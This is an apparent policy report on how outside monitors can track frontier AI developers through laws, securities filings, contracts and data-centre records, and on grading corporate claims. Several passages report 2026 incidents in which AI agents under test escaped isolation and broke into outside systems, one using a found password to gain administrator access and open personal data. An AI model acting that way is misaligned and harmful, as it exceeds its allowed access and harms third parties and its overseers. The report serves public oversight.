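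Knowing that a model passed 10²⁶ operations would reveal little about its size. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need about a month to perform that many operations. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, could do it in under two days.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, so a regulator could know about a dangerous unreleased model months before anyone relying on public sources had evidence of it.

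California law makes system cards somewhat more trustworthy by banning false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. An honest mistake isn't a violation if the company had reasonable grounds for the statement.

The EU requires the most useful technical information but keeps most of it confidential. Developers must record how much computing they used for training, how long training took and roughly how much energy it consumed, and give these records to the EU's AI Office if it asks. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks.

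A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the EU's rules. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model that poses a systemic risk. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Incident reports also go to authorities rather than the public. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, in combined form and without company names.

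California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers without hurting anyone could easily fall outside both definitions.

### How soon the public learned of the 2026 incidents

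This gap in the law matters because several times in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems. The dates show how long outsiders waited to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Three to five days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
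| Google's test agent reaches an outside system | May | September | Three to five months |
| A test agent gains access to an Australian Medicare system | June | September | Two to four months |

The public learned of the first attack quickly because the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A monitor who followed only OpenAI's announcements would have missed the first news of the attack.

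Fuller accounts came only on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI published a technical report that day, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

The Hugging Face incident also changed OpenAI's next system card. OpenAI ran the hacking test with the planted target in response to the incident, and the card describes the tighter controls the company introduced afterwards. UK AISI based its own simulation on real cases in which models had attacked open-source projects. System cards are therefore worth searching for past incidents, although they come out too late to serve as a warning.

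Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, but the earliest dated back to April. Google confirmed the May event only after a news outlet reported it. Without that report, the public might have found out later or not at all. Besides estimating revenue, journalists can thus push a company to confirm something that no public document contains.

A long delay between an incident and its disclosure doesn't prove that a company hid what it knew, because the company may not have noticed the incident for weeks. To judge its honesty, an outsider would need to know when its staff discovered the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring could report an incident months after it happened and still comply.

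Four incidents are too few to give a reliable average, and they probably make disclosure look faster than it is. An event that nobody has revealed yet can't appear in the table, so the longest delays are missing.

### Why securities filings are a poor place to look for these incidents

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the Google event all became public through other channels before any securities filing could have disclosed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were private companies in July, so none had to file a Form 8-K. Alphabet had to file 8-Ks, but the rule on cyberattacks probably didn't cover the Google event.

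That rule, Item 1.05, protects investors in a company that suffers an attack. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own information systems or the data in them. If Alphabet's agent entered someone else's system and left Alphabet's own data safe, Alphabet could reasonably conclude that Item 1.05 didn't apply. The company might still have to disclose the event if it led to a material lawsuit or loss, but that disclosure could come months later and would depend on the cost.

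Anthropic's October S-1 was its first chance to describe its breaches in a public filing. A general warning that models may act in unintended ways wouldn't count as a report of a particular breach. A monitor looking for such a report should search the S-1 and its amendments for "unauthorized access", "evaluation" and the names of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5.

The victim's filings may be more useful. A listed company must report a material break-in in an 8-K, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible, so the filing might mention only an unknown intruder. A monitor can compare the date and method of the attack with later disclosures from AI developers to help identify the intruder.

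## Judging whether a corporate statement can be relied on

When a company admits that its own AI agent broke into someone else's server, readers have little reason to doubt it, because the admission does the company no good. Most corporate statements about AI flatter the company that makes them. A monitor can decide which ones to record as facts by asking seven questions:

1. Who made the statement, and was that person in a position to know?
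2. What document is it in, and what would a false version cost the company?
3. Does it describe the past or the future?
4. Does it bind anyone, or only express an intention?
5. Has an auditor or a named outside tester checked it?
6. Who gains if people believe it?
7. What figure from someone else could contradict it?

The last question matters most, because a match with a figure that the speaker doesn't control can make up for a weak source. For example, the press estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from unnamed people but was only about 2% too low. The third question limits all the others, since even an honest executive in a carefully checked prospectus can't report something that hasn't happened yet.

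The answers lead to one of four grades.

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | A past event or signed contract that an auditor has tested or an independent figure supports | Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion |
| Probable | A past event that a company describes in a securities filing, without an outside check | Anthropic's account of a delay in training |
| Claimed | A past event that someone who gains from it describes elsewhere | OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves about half as often as its predecessor |
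| Planned | Anything that hasn't happened yet | Anthropic's aim of doubling its capacity in 2027 |

A contract often needs two grades, one for the agreement itself and one for what it is expected to deliver. The agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX is established, because both companies have described it in a prospectus. The full capacity that SpaceX expects to deliver in December 2026 counts as planned until SpaceX delivers it.

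### Exaggeration

Regulators call exaggerated or misleading claims about AI "AI-washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled two early cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had never built the system it described. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Together they paid $400,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. By comparison, the SEC obtained $8.2 billion from all its cases that financial year, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

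Delphia made its claims about using clients' data in documents it filed with the SEC as well as on its website, so a filing can contain a plain falsehood. It kept making them until 2023, even though it had told SEC examiners in 2021 that it wasn't using the data as claimed.

Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that its early units ran on another company's technology. Presto had also claimed that its own later version removed the need for people to take orders, although people still helped with the vast majority of them. A careful reader of Presto's filings could have caught the human involvement more than a year earlier. In December 2023 Bloomberg reported from those filings that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders.

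Nate, a private company, made a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that the app worked automatically over 90% of the time. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that contractors overseas entered the orders by hand. The technology news site The Information had already reported Nate's reliance on human workers in 2022.

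In the Presto and Nate cases, the evidence against the claim was a large workforce that the company had to hire and pay. If a developer exaggerated its computing capacity, the evidence would instead be a lack of matching electricity supply and cloud bills. None of these four companies trained frontier models, so the cases show how AI-washing works but not how common it is among frontier developers.

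Researchers have tried to automate the comparison between claims and evidence. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied 4,892 companies listed in mainland China. They argue that sophisticated companies write cautiously in annual reports and make bolder claims in videos, promotional material and social media posts. Their system picks out individual claims, looks for support in a company's images and videos, and compares the claims with the company's patents, hiring, research spending and signs of computing infrastructure.

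Wen and Guo's system scored 0.88 out of 1 at identifying AI-washing, well ahead of systems that used only text. That score probably overstates its accuracy. To find likely cases for experts to label, Wen and Guo looked for companies that talked about AI a lot but invested little in it. They then gave the system data on investment, so it could partly relearn the rule they had used to choose the cases. Checking a company's boldest claims against its most cautious document is still sound, and a monitor can do it by hand.

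### Announcements that sound like contracts

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Many headlines called this a $100 billion deal, although the companies had signed only a letter of intent.

Two months later, Nvidia listed the 10-gigawatt partnership among its recent achievements in its quarterly results press release, but in its 10-Q the same day it warned investors that there was "no assurance" it would sign a definitive agreement with OpenAI. It gave a similar warning in its annual report in February 2026.

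A few days after the annual report appeared, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in a funding round that eventually reached $122 billion. Jensen Huang said in March that the full $100 billion was probably no longer on offer. Anyone who had recorded the original $100 billion as a commitment would have overstated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

The error in computing capacity could have been even larger. Ten gigawatts would provide about 12 million H100e at 1,210 H100e per megawatt, the ratio for Nvidia's Blackwell racks. That is seven times Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The announcement was good evidence of what the two companies hoped to do, and a monitor should have graded it "planned".

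The wording of contractual commitments needs careful reading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will spend "at least $110.0 billion" with Amazon by April 2036 and "up to $120.5 billion" with SpaceX by some time in 2029. Because the Amazon figure is a minimum and the SpaceX figure is a maximum, adding them gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for Anthropic's combined spending with the two companies.

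Press totals for Anthropic's commitments differ partly because some count only firm ones. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts firm commitments at $417 billion or more, and says that including cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double the total. A reader who doesn't check which contracts a total includes could therefore understate the full amount by almost half.

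### Revenue that two companies count differently

A true, audited statement about the past can still mislead someone who compares it with another company's. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn revenue from customers who buy their models through a cloud provider, but they count it differently.

Under American accounting rules, a company that controls a product until the customer gets it (a principal) reports the full price as revenue, while one that arranges the sale for someone else (an agent) reports only its fee. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic appears to record the whole $100 as revenue and Amazon's cut as an expense. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that sales through cloud providers brought in $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic paid the providers about $351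 million of that in fees, or 16 cents per dollar, and listed it under sales, marketing and partnerships.

Microsoft, by contrast, sold OpenAI's models as part of its own cloud service. In 2025 it reportedly passed on about 20% of those sales to OpenAI, which counted only that share as revenue. A $100 customer payment would therefore add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but about $20 to OpenAI's. Both treatments can be correct, because the contracts give the cloud provider different roles.

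The difference affects the comparison of the two companies' costs. In 2025, OpenAI's operating costs were $2.60 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's were about $2.75. Subtracting the $351 million in fees from both Anthropic's costs and its revenue raises its costs per dollar of revenue to about $2.90, which doubles the gap between the companies.

The fees Anthropic pays to sales partners grew much faster than its sales in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year compared with a year earlier. Subtracting that increase from first-half revenue of $16.3 billion leaves $13.6 billion, about 17% less, and raises computing costs from 55% of revenue to 66%. For 2025 as a whole, the adjustment lowered revenue by only about 8%, so whether fees are subtracted also affects how fast Anthropic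 seems to be growing.

OpenAI has used the difference against Anthropic. In a memo that leaked in April 2026, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed that Anthropic's method inflated its run-rate, which Anthropic then put at about $30 billion, by roughly $8 billion. The later figures suggest she was right about the method but probably exaggerated its effect. At their average share for the first half of the year, the fees would have been about $5 billion of the $30 billion. Dresser was in no position to know the terms of Anthropic's contracts, and OpenAI stood to gain if investors believed her.

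A monitor can avoid most of this trouble by comparing what the two companies spend on computing instead of what they earn.

### Counting boilerplate

Many statements about AI in annual reports contain almost no information, even though they are neither false nor misleading. Three large studies have tried to measure how common such statements are.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched over 30,000 10-Ks from more than 7,000 American companies for AI keywords. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, which suggests that many were copying a standard warning. The team then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and found that many were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

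In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain, and rated how substantive each passage was on a three-point scale. A passage was boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in almost any report. A substantive passage had to explain how the harm would come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One of their examples of a substantive passage describes a company setting aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with European law by a stated date.

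In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, about one in ten of those that mentioned the risk, met the standard for substantive disclosure. Across all the years, just seven reports described a specific harm that AI had already caused.

The 4.3% probably understates the share of reports that contain something useful. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the most common rating among its passages, so a report with one excellent paragraph and several vague ones wouldn't count. Their check of the classifier may also overstate its accuracy, because one person labelled 474 passages and then reconsidered every disagreement after seeing the model's answer. By that check, the model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk were about risk.

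British auditors have to confirm that the part of the report describing these risks is consistent with the accounts. This check could expose a company that falsely claims to have spent £5 million on safeguards, but it doesn't test general statements such as "AI is evolving rapidly".

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, studied claims of AI use as well as warnings. He extracted 26,279 passages about AI from 33,064 annual, quarterly and current reports that members of the S&P 500 index of large American companies filed between 2017 and 2025. A language model classified each passage three times. The model had to identify the company or one of its units, an AI technology, what the company used it for, and an explicit statement that it was already in use. Karasan then corrected the totals using a human check of 1,000 passages.

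These operational statements fell from 25.76% of AI passages in 2017–2022 to 13.45% in 2023–2025. It would be easy to conclude that companies had stopped describing real uses of AI and started talking about it instead, but the number of operational statements per filing more than tripled. Passages about AI of every kind grew 6.3-fold:

6.3 × 13.45 ÷ 25.76 ≈ 3.3

Karasan concludes that general talk diluted the useful disclosures but did not replace them. About 89% of the growth was in other material, mostly general or unclear statements rather than plans or trials. The share of useful disclosures also fell in 10-Ks alone, by 11.29 percentage points, so the decline doesn't depend on earnings releases.

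Karasan can't say how many relevant passages his keywords missed, and an operational statement is still only a company's claim. But the main lesson for a monitor doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Someone who counted mentions of AI would have concluded that its use at large companies had grown about sixfold, when even the companies reported only about half that growth.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk

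CBS News counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an average of 13 pages for recent annual reports from the 500 largest American companies. The greater length isn't a sign of candour, because a prospectus usually has a longer list of risks than an annual report. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly include a sprawling set of risks.

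Jaworski and Sutton's test works better than a page count. A monitor can check whether OpenAI could print each risk factor unchanged in its own prospectus.

Much of the risk disclosure in Anthropic's S-1 is too generic to be useful. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes a warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", along with Anthropic's remark that runs can last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Any developer could write the same, and "many millions" is nearly useless from a company that spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. thezvi, who read the relevant parts closely and skipped much of the rest, found S-1s mostly repetitive boilerplate but thought the parts that matter still needed attention.

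Risk factors can describe real events. Anthropic disclosed in its risk factors that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model while it improved its defences against theft of the model's weights. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts the delay at more than a month.

Anthropic also described cybersecurity tests in which four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A mistake during tests with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. While working on an impossible task, one of them found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and opened someone's personal data. Anthropic didn't name the organisations. NDTV calls these failures previously undisclosed, but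 they sound much like the breaches Anthropic announced in July, so a monitor shouldn't count them as new incidents without comparing the details.

NDTV Profit reports a third case from the filing. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets, and that the group got into a few of them.

These passages are well above the norm by Jaworski and Sutton's standard. Anthropic explains how problems arose, such as through a test environment with a live internet connection, and how it responded, such as by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning. Only seven of the 9,821 British reports described actual harm from AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the British companies, because most of them use AI rather than build it and so have fewer accidents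 of their own to report.

The law gives Anthropic a reason to be specific about past events. Google's parent company found a privacy failure, then warned investors about such failures as a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investors could sue, because describing an event as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead. If a company warns only that something "could" happen, a monitor therefore has some evidence that it hadn't happened by that date, or at least not in a form the company considered material.

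Anthropic's claim that it delayed pre-training is more believable than most claims about safety. The company made the claim in a prospectus and warned in the same passage that such pauses could reduce revenue and let competitors get ahead. But Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, so the admission isn't entirely against its interest. Without an outside check, the claim is graded "probable".

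Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for writing little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The criticism is fair, but a monitor can still use what Anthropic told investors. For example, the filing's account of the stored password explains how an AI agent got into a stranger's computer, even though Anthropic included it because such failures could cost shareholders money.

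### When it pays to look small

All the grades above are based on how companies behave now, when they mostly gain by looking large. A big computing budget attracts customers, staff and investors, so the obvious lie is to exaggerate, and the obvious check is whether the claimed chips exist. Under an international agreement that limited AI, a developer near the limit would gain by looking small. Its accurate statements from 2026 wouldn't show that it was still telling the truth, because it had no reason to hide chips then.

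The objection applies to the methods as well as the companies. The SEC's cases against Delphia, Presto and Nate all concerned overstated claims. Wen and Guo looked for companies that talk a lot about AI but invest little in it, and a company hiding a data centre would do the opposite.

Defenders of the public record can reply that most of what keeps companies honest would remain in place under an agreement. Executives could still be sued or imprisoned for false filings, auditors would still examine the accounts, and suppliers would still report their sales. All of these would help, but some more than others.

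Liability might even become stronger, because a breach of the agreement could lead to heavy fines or the loss of a licence. Investors would then badly need to know about a secret data centre, and a false statement about it could be securities fraud as well as a breach. But a company that wants to look small can stop publishing figures, as CoreWeave did with its chip counts in 2025, and investors generally can't sue over silence alone.

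Liability also arises only after someone discovers the truth. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Like a developer under a cap, it had a limit to stay under. It was a listed company with audited accounts throughout, but those accounts didn't cover emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust from moving cars, and American regulators made the case public in September 2015. The SEC didn't sue until March 2019, when it alleged that Volkswagen had sold more than $13 billion of bonds and other debt securities in the United States while executives knew about the excess emissions.

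Auditors are less likely to catch a company hiding chips than one claiming chips it doesn't have. They worry most about assets that don't exist and debts left off the books, because those errors usually hurt investors. A developer that bought chips in secret would still have to account for the money, so a very large purchase would be hard to hide. But it could truthfully describe the purchase as "servers", because the balance sheet has no separate line for AI chips.

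Auditors of very large companies might also not pursue errors worth billions of dollars. By a common rule of thumb, an error is potentially material once it reaches about 5% of yearly pre-tax profit. Alphabet made roughly $200 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 5% of that is $10 billion. At the late-2025 price of about $16,400 per H100e, that would buy 600,000 H100e, or about 200,000 with buildings, networks and power included. Alphabet's auditor may well use a lower threshold, and the SEC doesn't excuse a deliberate misstatement because it is small. But an audit that is good enough for investors could still miss a cluster large enough to matter under an agreement.

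Counterparties are the best of the three safeguards, as long as they don't share the developer's motive to conceal. Nvidia would still want its shareholders to know about every chip it sold, so the world total for chip sales should remain fairly reliable. If the agreement also limited chip sales, both the buyer and the seller would benefit from hiding a deal, and their accounts would no longer be independent evidence.

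American export controls already give some buyers a reason to understate how many chips they own, and outsiders know much less about those buyers' holdings. The high end of Epoch AI's range for Nvidia chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end. The ratio is 2.7 for Meta's AI laboratory, which has the most uncertain estimate of the five developers. Nvidia's accounts included the sales but did not show where the chips went.

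The reply is therefore strongest for global totals and for very large, visible purchases by listed companies. It is weaker on who owns a particular chip, and weakest on how the owner uses it. Under an agreement, a monitor would have to reverse the sixth question, treating a claim of low capacity as self-serving and a claim of high capacity as an admission against the company's interest.

Monitors can prepare for companies to understate their computing capacity later by saving what they publish now, while they still want to look large. SpaceX, for example, said it had 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in March 2026, so it couldn't later declare half that without explaining where the rest went. This baseline will become outdated quickly. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing at its estimated 2026 rate, today's chips will make up less than half the total within about two years.

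## What companies may lawfully keep secret

A developer that wants to look small rarely needs to lie, because it can lawfully leave out so much. Some omissions are so ordinary that they leave no trace in a document, while others come with a notice that something is missing.

### Facts lost in larger totals

Most facts go undisclosed because they aren't material. Companies don't list the facts they judged immaterial, so a monitor can't distinguish a training run that never happened from one that was too small to report.

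Large companies also combine the financial results of their AI laboratories with those of other activities. American accounting rules require separate figures for each important "segment", roughly a part of the business that earns revenue and whose results the top executive regularly reviews. A segment usually counts as important if it has at least 10% of the company's revenue, profit or assets. A laboratory that mostly does research for the rest of the company may not count as a segment.

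Until early 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind within Other Bets, a segment for ventures such as Waymo's self-driving cars. It then moved the laboratory to Alphabet-level activities, the mixed expense line that Epoch AI found hard to use. Companies that rearrange their segments normally have to recalculate earlier years, and comparing the old and new figures can reveal what moved. Alphabet originally reported a 2022 loss of about $6.1 billion for Other Bets, then recalculated it as $4.6 billion. DeepMind probably explains much of the $1.5 billion difference, although Alphabet also changed how it divided shared costs at the same time.

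A company can also withhold its customers' names, calling even the largest "Customer A". Until 2020, SEC rules required companies to name a customer if losing it would badly hurt the business. The SEC replaced this with a general duty to describe any material dependence on certain customers. A cloud provider can therefore report that one buyer supplies half its revenue without revealing that the buyer is OpenAI.

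### Redacted contracts

Item 601(b)(10) of the SEC's Regulation S-K lets a company redact parts of a contract that it has to attach to a filing. Before April 2019, the company had to ask the SEC first. The 2019 rules let companies redact without asking, as long as the missing terms were immaterial and publishing them would cause competitive harm. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, dissented from dropping the requirement to ask.

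The SEC has since dropped the test of competitive harm, so a company no longer has to show that a competitor could use the terms it removes. Troutman (2020), another law firm, explains that the change brought the rule closer to the Supreme Court's definition of "confidential". The terms must still be immaterial, and the company must customarily and actually treat them as private, according to Skadden (2024). SEC staff can still demand the full text and make the company restore anything it shouldn't have removed.

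The older system had one advantage for outsiders, because permission to withhold terms expired, whereas redactions under the current rule don't. When the permission expired, the company generally had to renew it or file the full text if the contract still mattered.

Redacted contracts are easy to find because companies have to label them. The SEC's *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* (2019) requires companies to mark the contract in the list of exhibits, put a prominent statement on its first page, and use brackets to show where text is missing. Redactions can be extensive: in one contract on the SEC's website, involving the biotechnology company SomaLogic, they cover even some of the defined terms.

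A cloud provider would struggle to argue that a contract's total price is immaterial if the contract supplied half its revenue, but it could probably redact the price per chip and the delivery dates. If the customer also files the contract, it makes its own redactions, so the two versions may omit different details. A monitor should therefore compare both versions of any contract that Anthropic and SpaceX each file.

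### Confidential drafts and private companies

Anthropic submitted its first draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published the S-1 on 26 October, 147 days later. Before then, outsiders learned what was in the draft only because Reuters saw a copy in September.

The drafts can still be useful after the public version appears. Business Standard, which carried the Reuters report, linked $417 billion of commitments to 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity, but Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figure in the public S-1. Reuters may have got the number elsewhere, or Anthropic may have removed it from a draft. A monitor can find out by comparing the drafts, which are now on EDGAR.

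OpenAI's draft had been confidential for about six months by December 2026. If OpenAI abandons its listing before filing publicly, the draft may never become public.

A company can also stay private as long as it can raise enough money without selling shares to the public. Under American law, it must start filing reports once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who aren't "accredited" (broadly, wealthy or professional investors). Most employees who received shares as pay don't count, and a fund that pools many people's money normally counts as one shareholder. The test depends on the number of shareholders rather than the size of the company, so OpenAI can raise enormous sums without publishing accounts.

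### Trade secrets under AI laws

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Unlike the SEC's rule for contracts, the law requires developers to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. If OpenAI removed a danger threshold from its safety framework, for example, it would have to say what kind of detail it had cut. Developers must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

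The reports that developers send to California in confidence are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU's AI Office also has to protect trade secrets in the technical documents it receives. Anyone can request documents from EU institutions, but the institutions can withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

### Data centres under code names

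Companies often conceal who is behind a data centre from the moment they start looking for land. In states such as Delaware and Nevada, people can set up a company without disclosing its owners, according to Quartz (2026). Developers buy land and apply for permits through these shell companies, and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The shell companies exist mainly to hide their owners' names, unlike the special-purpose vehicles that finance data centres.

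Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data center projects. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found NDAs and apparent shell companies in most of them. WWNO's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026) reports that researchers in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects.

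In December 2023, the development agency of Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with a company called Balloonist LLC. Wisconsin Watch found that the agreement mentioned neither a data centre nor Meta, the company behind the project. Officials in Rosemount, Minnesota, referred to another Meta site as "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune, the city approved a development plan and rezoned the land without publicly saying what the building was for.

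NDAs can keep a lot of computing capacity hidden for more than a year. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, state officials began signing NDAs with the data-centre company Applied Digital in December 2024, but the state didn't announce the project until May 2026. WWNO reports that the first phase is 300 megawatts. At the Abilene site's ratio of 864 H100 equivalents per megawatt, that would support about 260,000 H100 equivalents, or fewer if the 300 megawatts includes cooling.

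Records in other towns often contain clues about who is behind a shell company. Farmington, Minnesota, signed an NDA with Amber Kestral LLC in 2021 for a project that never went ahead. Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn't get answers about a proposed data center* (2025) notes that a company with the same name later turned out to be behind Meta's Rosemount site. In Arkansas, one person managed two shell companies that worked on projects for Google. A monitor who finds an unfamiliar company should therefore search for its name, managers and lawyers in other towns' records.

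Public records requests also help, but the results vary. A transparency advocate told the Star Tribune that an NDA can't override Minnesota's public records law. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that student researchers in Virginia obtained many agreements, but two counties withheld some companies' names. In Tucson, Arizona, outsiders learned that Amazon Web Services was behind "Project Blue" only after someone sent a journalist the wrong document, according to Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*.

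Some investigators have a financial interest in what they find. Hunterbrook Media, the news outlet that published *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*, has an affiliated investment fund. The fund declared no positions related to that article, but a monitor should still check the permits and land records behind such reports.

Companies can easily hide who the tenants of a large building are, even though the building itself is hard to hide for long. Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon data centres in Mississippi by comparing satellite images with a known Amazon site. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it, or how much of it each tenant has. For example, Amazon could own a visible data centre while its contract with Anthropic for the chips inside stayed secret.

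Local secrecy became less acceptable during 2026. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in November with exceptions for some business information. But the pledges don't always cover the companies' partners. Saxena (2026) reports in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still has two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

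In August, Pennsylvania's governor banned data-centre NDAs for the agencies he oversees. California has passed new laws on data-centre reporting and water use, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants local governments to make every applicant name the shell companies, operators and financiers involved.

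### The national-security exemption

The most unusual exemption is in section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Companies that report to the SEC must normally keep accurate books and maintain controls over their assets. According to the text published by the Federal Reserve, the exemption lifts both duties for anyone who cooperates with a federal agency on a national-security matter under a specific written directive from the agency's head.

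The agency head needs the president's authority to issue the directive. President George W. Bush's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (Federal Register, 2006) gave the director of national intelligence the job of granting that authority, though a later president could reassign it. Each directive must set out the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. Every October, the agency sends a summary of the matters its directives covered to the congressional intelligence committees, but not to the public.

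This exemption doesn't remove a company's duty to file annual and quarterly reports, which is in a different subsection. Accounting Today's *Intelligence Director Can Excuse SEC Filings* overstated the exemption by describing it as a power to excuse companies from basic filing requirements. If an intelligence agency secretly paid Alphabet to build a training cluster, a directive could let Alphabet record the project in its books under a cover description, but Alphabet would still have to file a 10-K.

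Congress considered the national-security exemption in 1977, when it was drafting the requirement that companies keep accurate books. According to a document from the SEC Historical Society (1977), the concern was that a company could break the new law by keeping a secret national-security project out of its books or from its accountants. The document adds that the exemption must not block appropriate SEC inquiries or hide illegal activity.

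Despite that safeguard, William McLucas, a former SEC enforcement chief, warned in *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules*, a BusinessWeek article copied by Infowarrior, that some companies might "play fast and loose with their numbers". Outsiders can't tell how often agencies use the exemption. It does little for OpenAI, since private companies generally don't have the duties it waives.

A separate rule, which is more likely to matter, bars companies from including classified information in a prospectus or any other document filed with the SEC. eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* sets out this rule for share offerings. The company must take the material to the relevant agency before filing, then submit a written statement from the agency in place of the material.

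Defence companies can keep the details of classified work secret while reporting its financial results. In July 2025, Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics programme without disclosing what it was building. A listed AI developer with a large classified contract might disclose just as little. But accounting rules treat the federal government as a single customer, so the developer would at least have to report the government's share of its revenue once that share reached 10%.

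Known government contracts with AI developers have been much smaller than that. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For OpenAI, the maximum was about 1.2% of the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. Classified contracts could be larger, and outsiders might not know.

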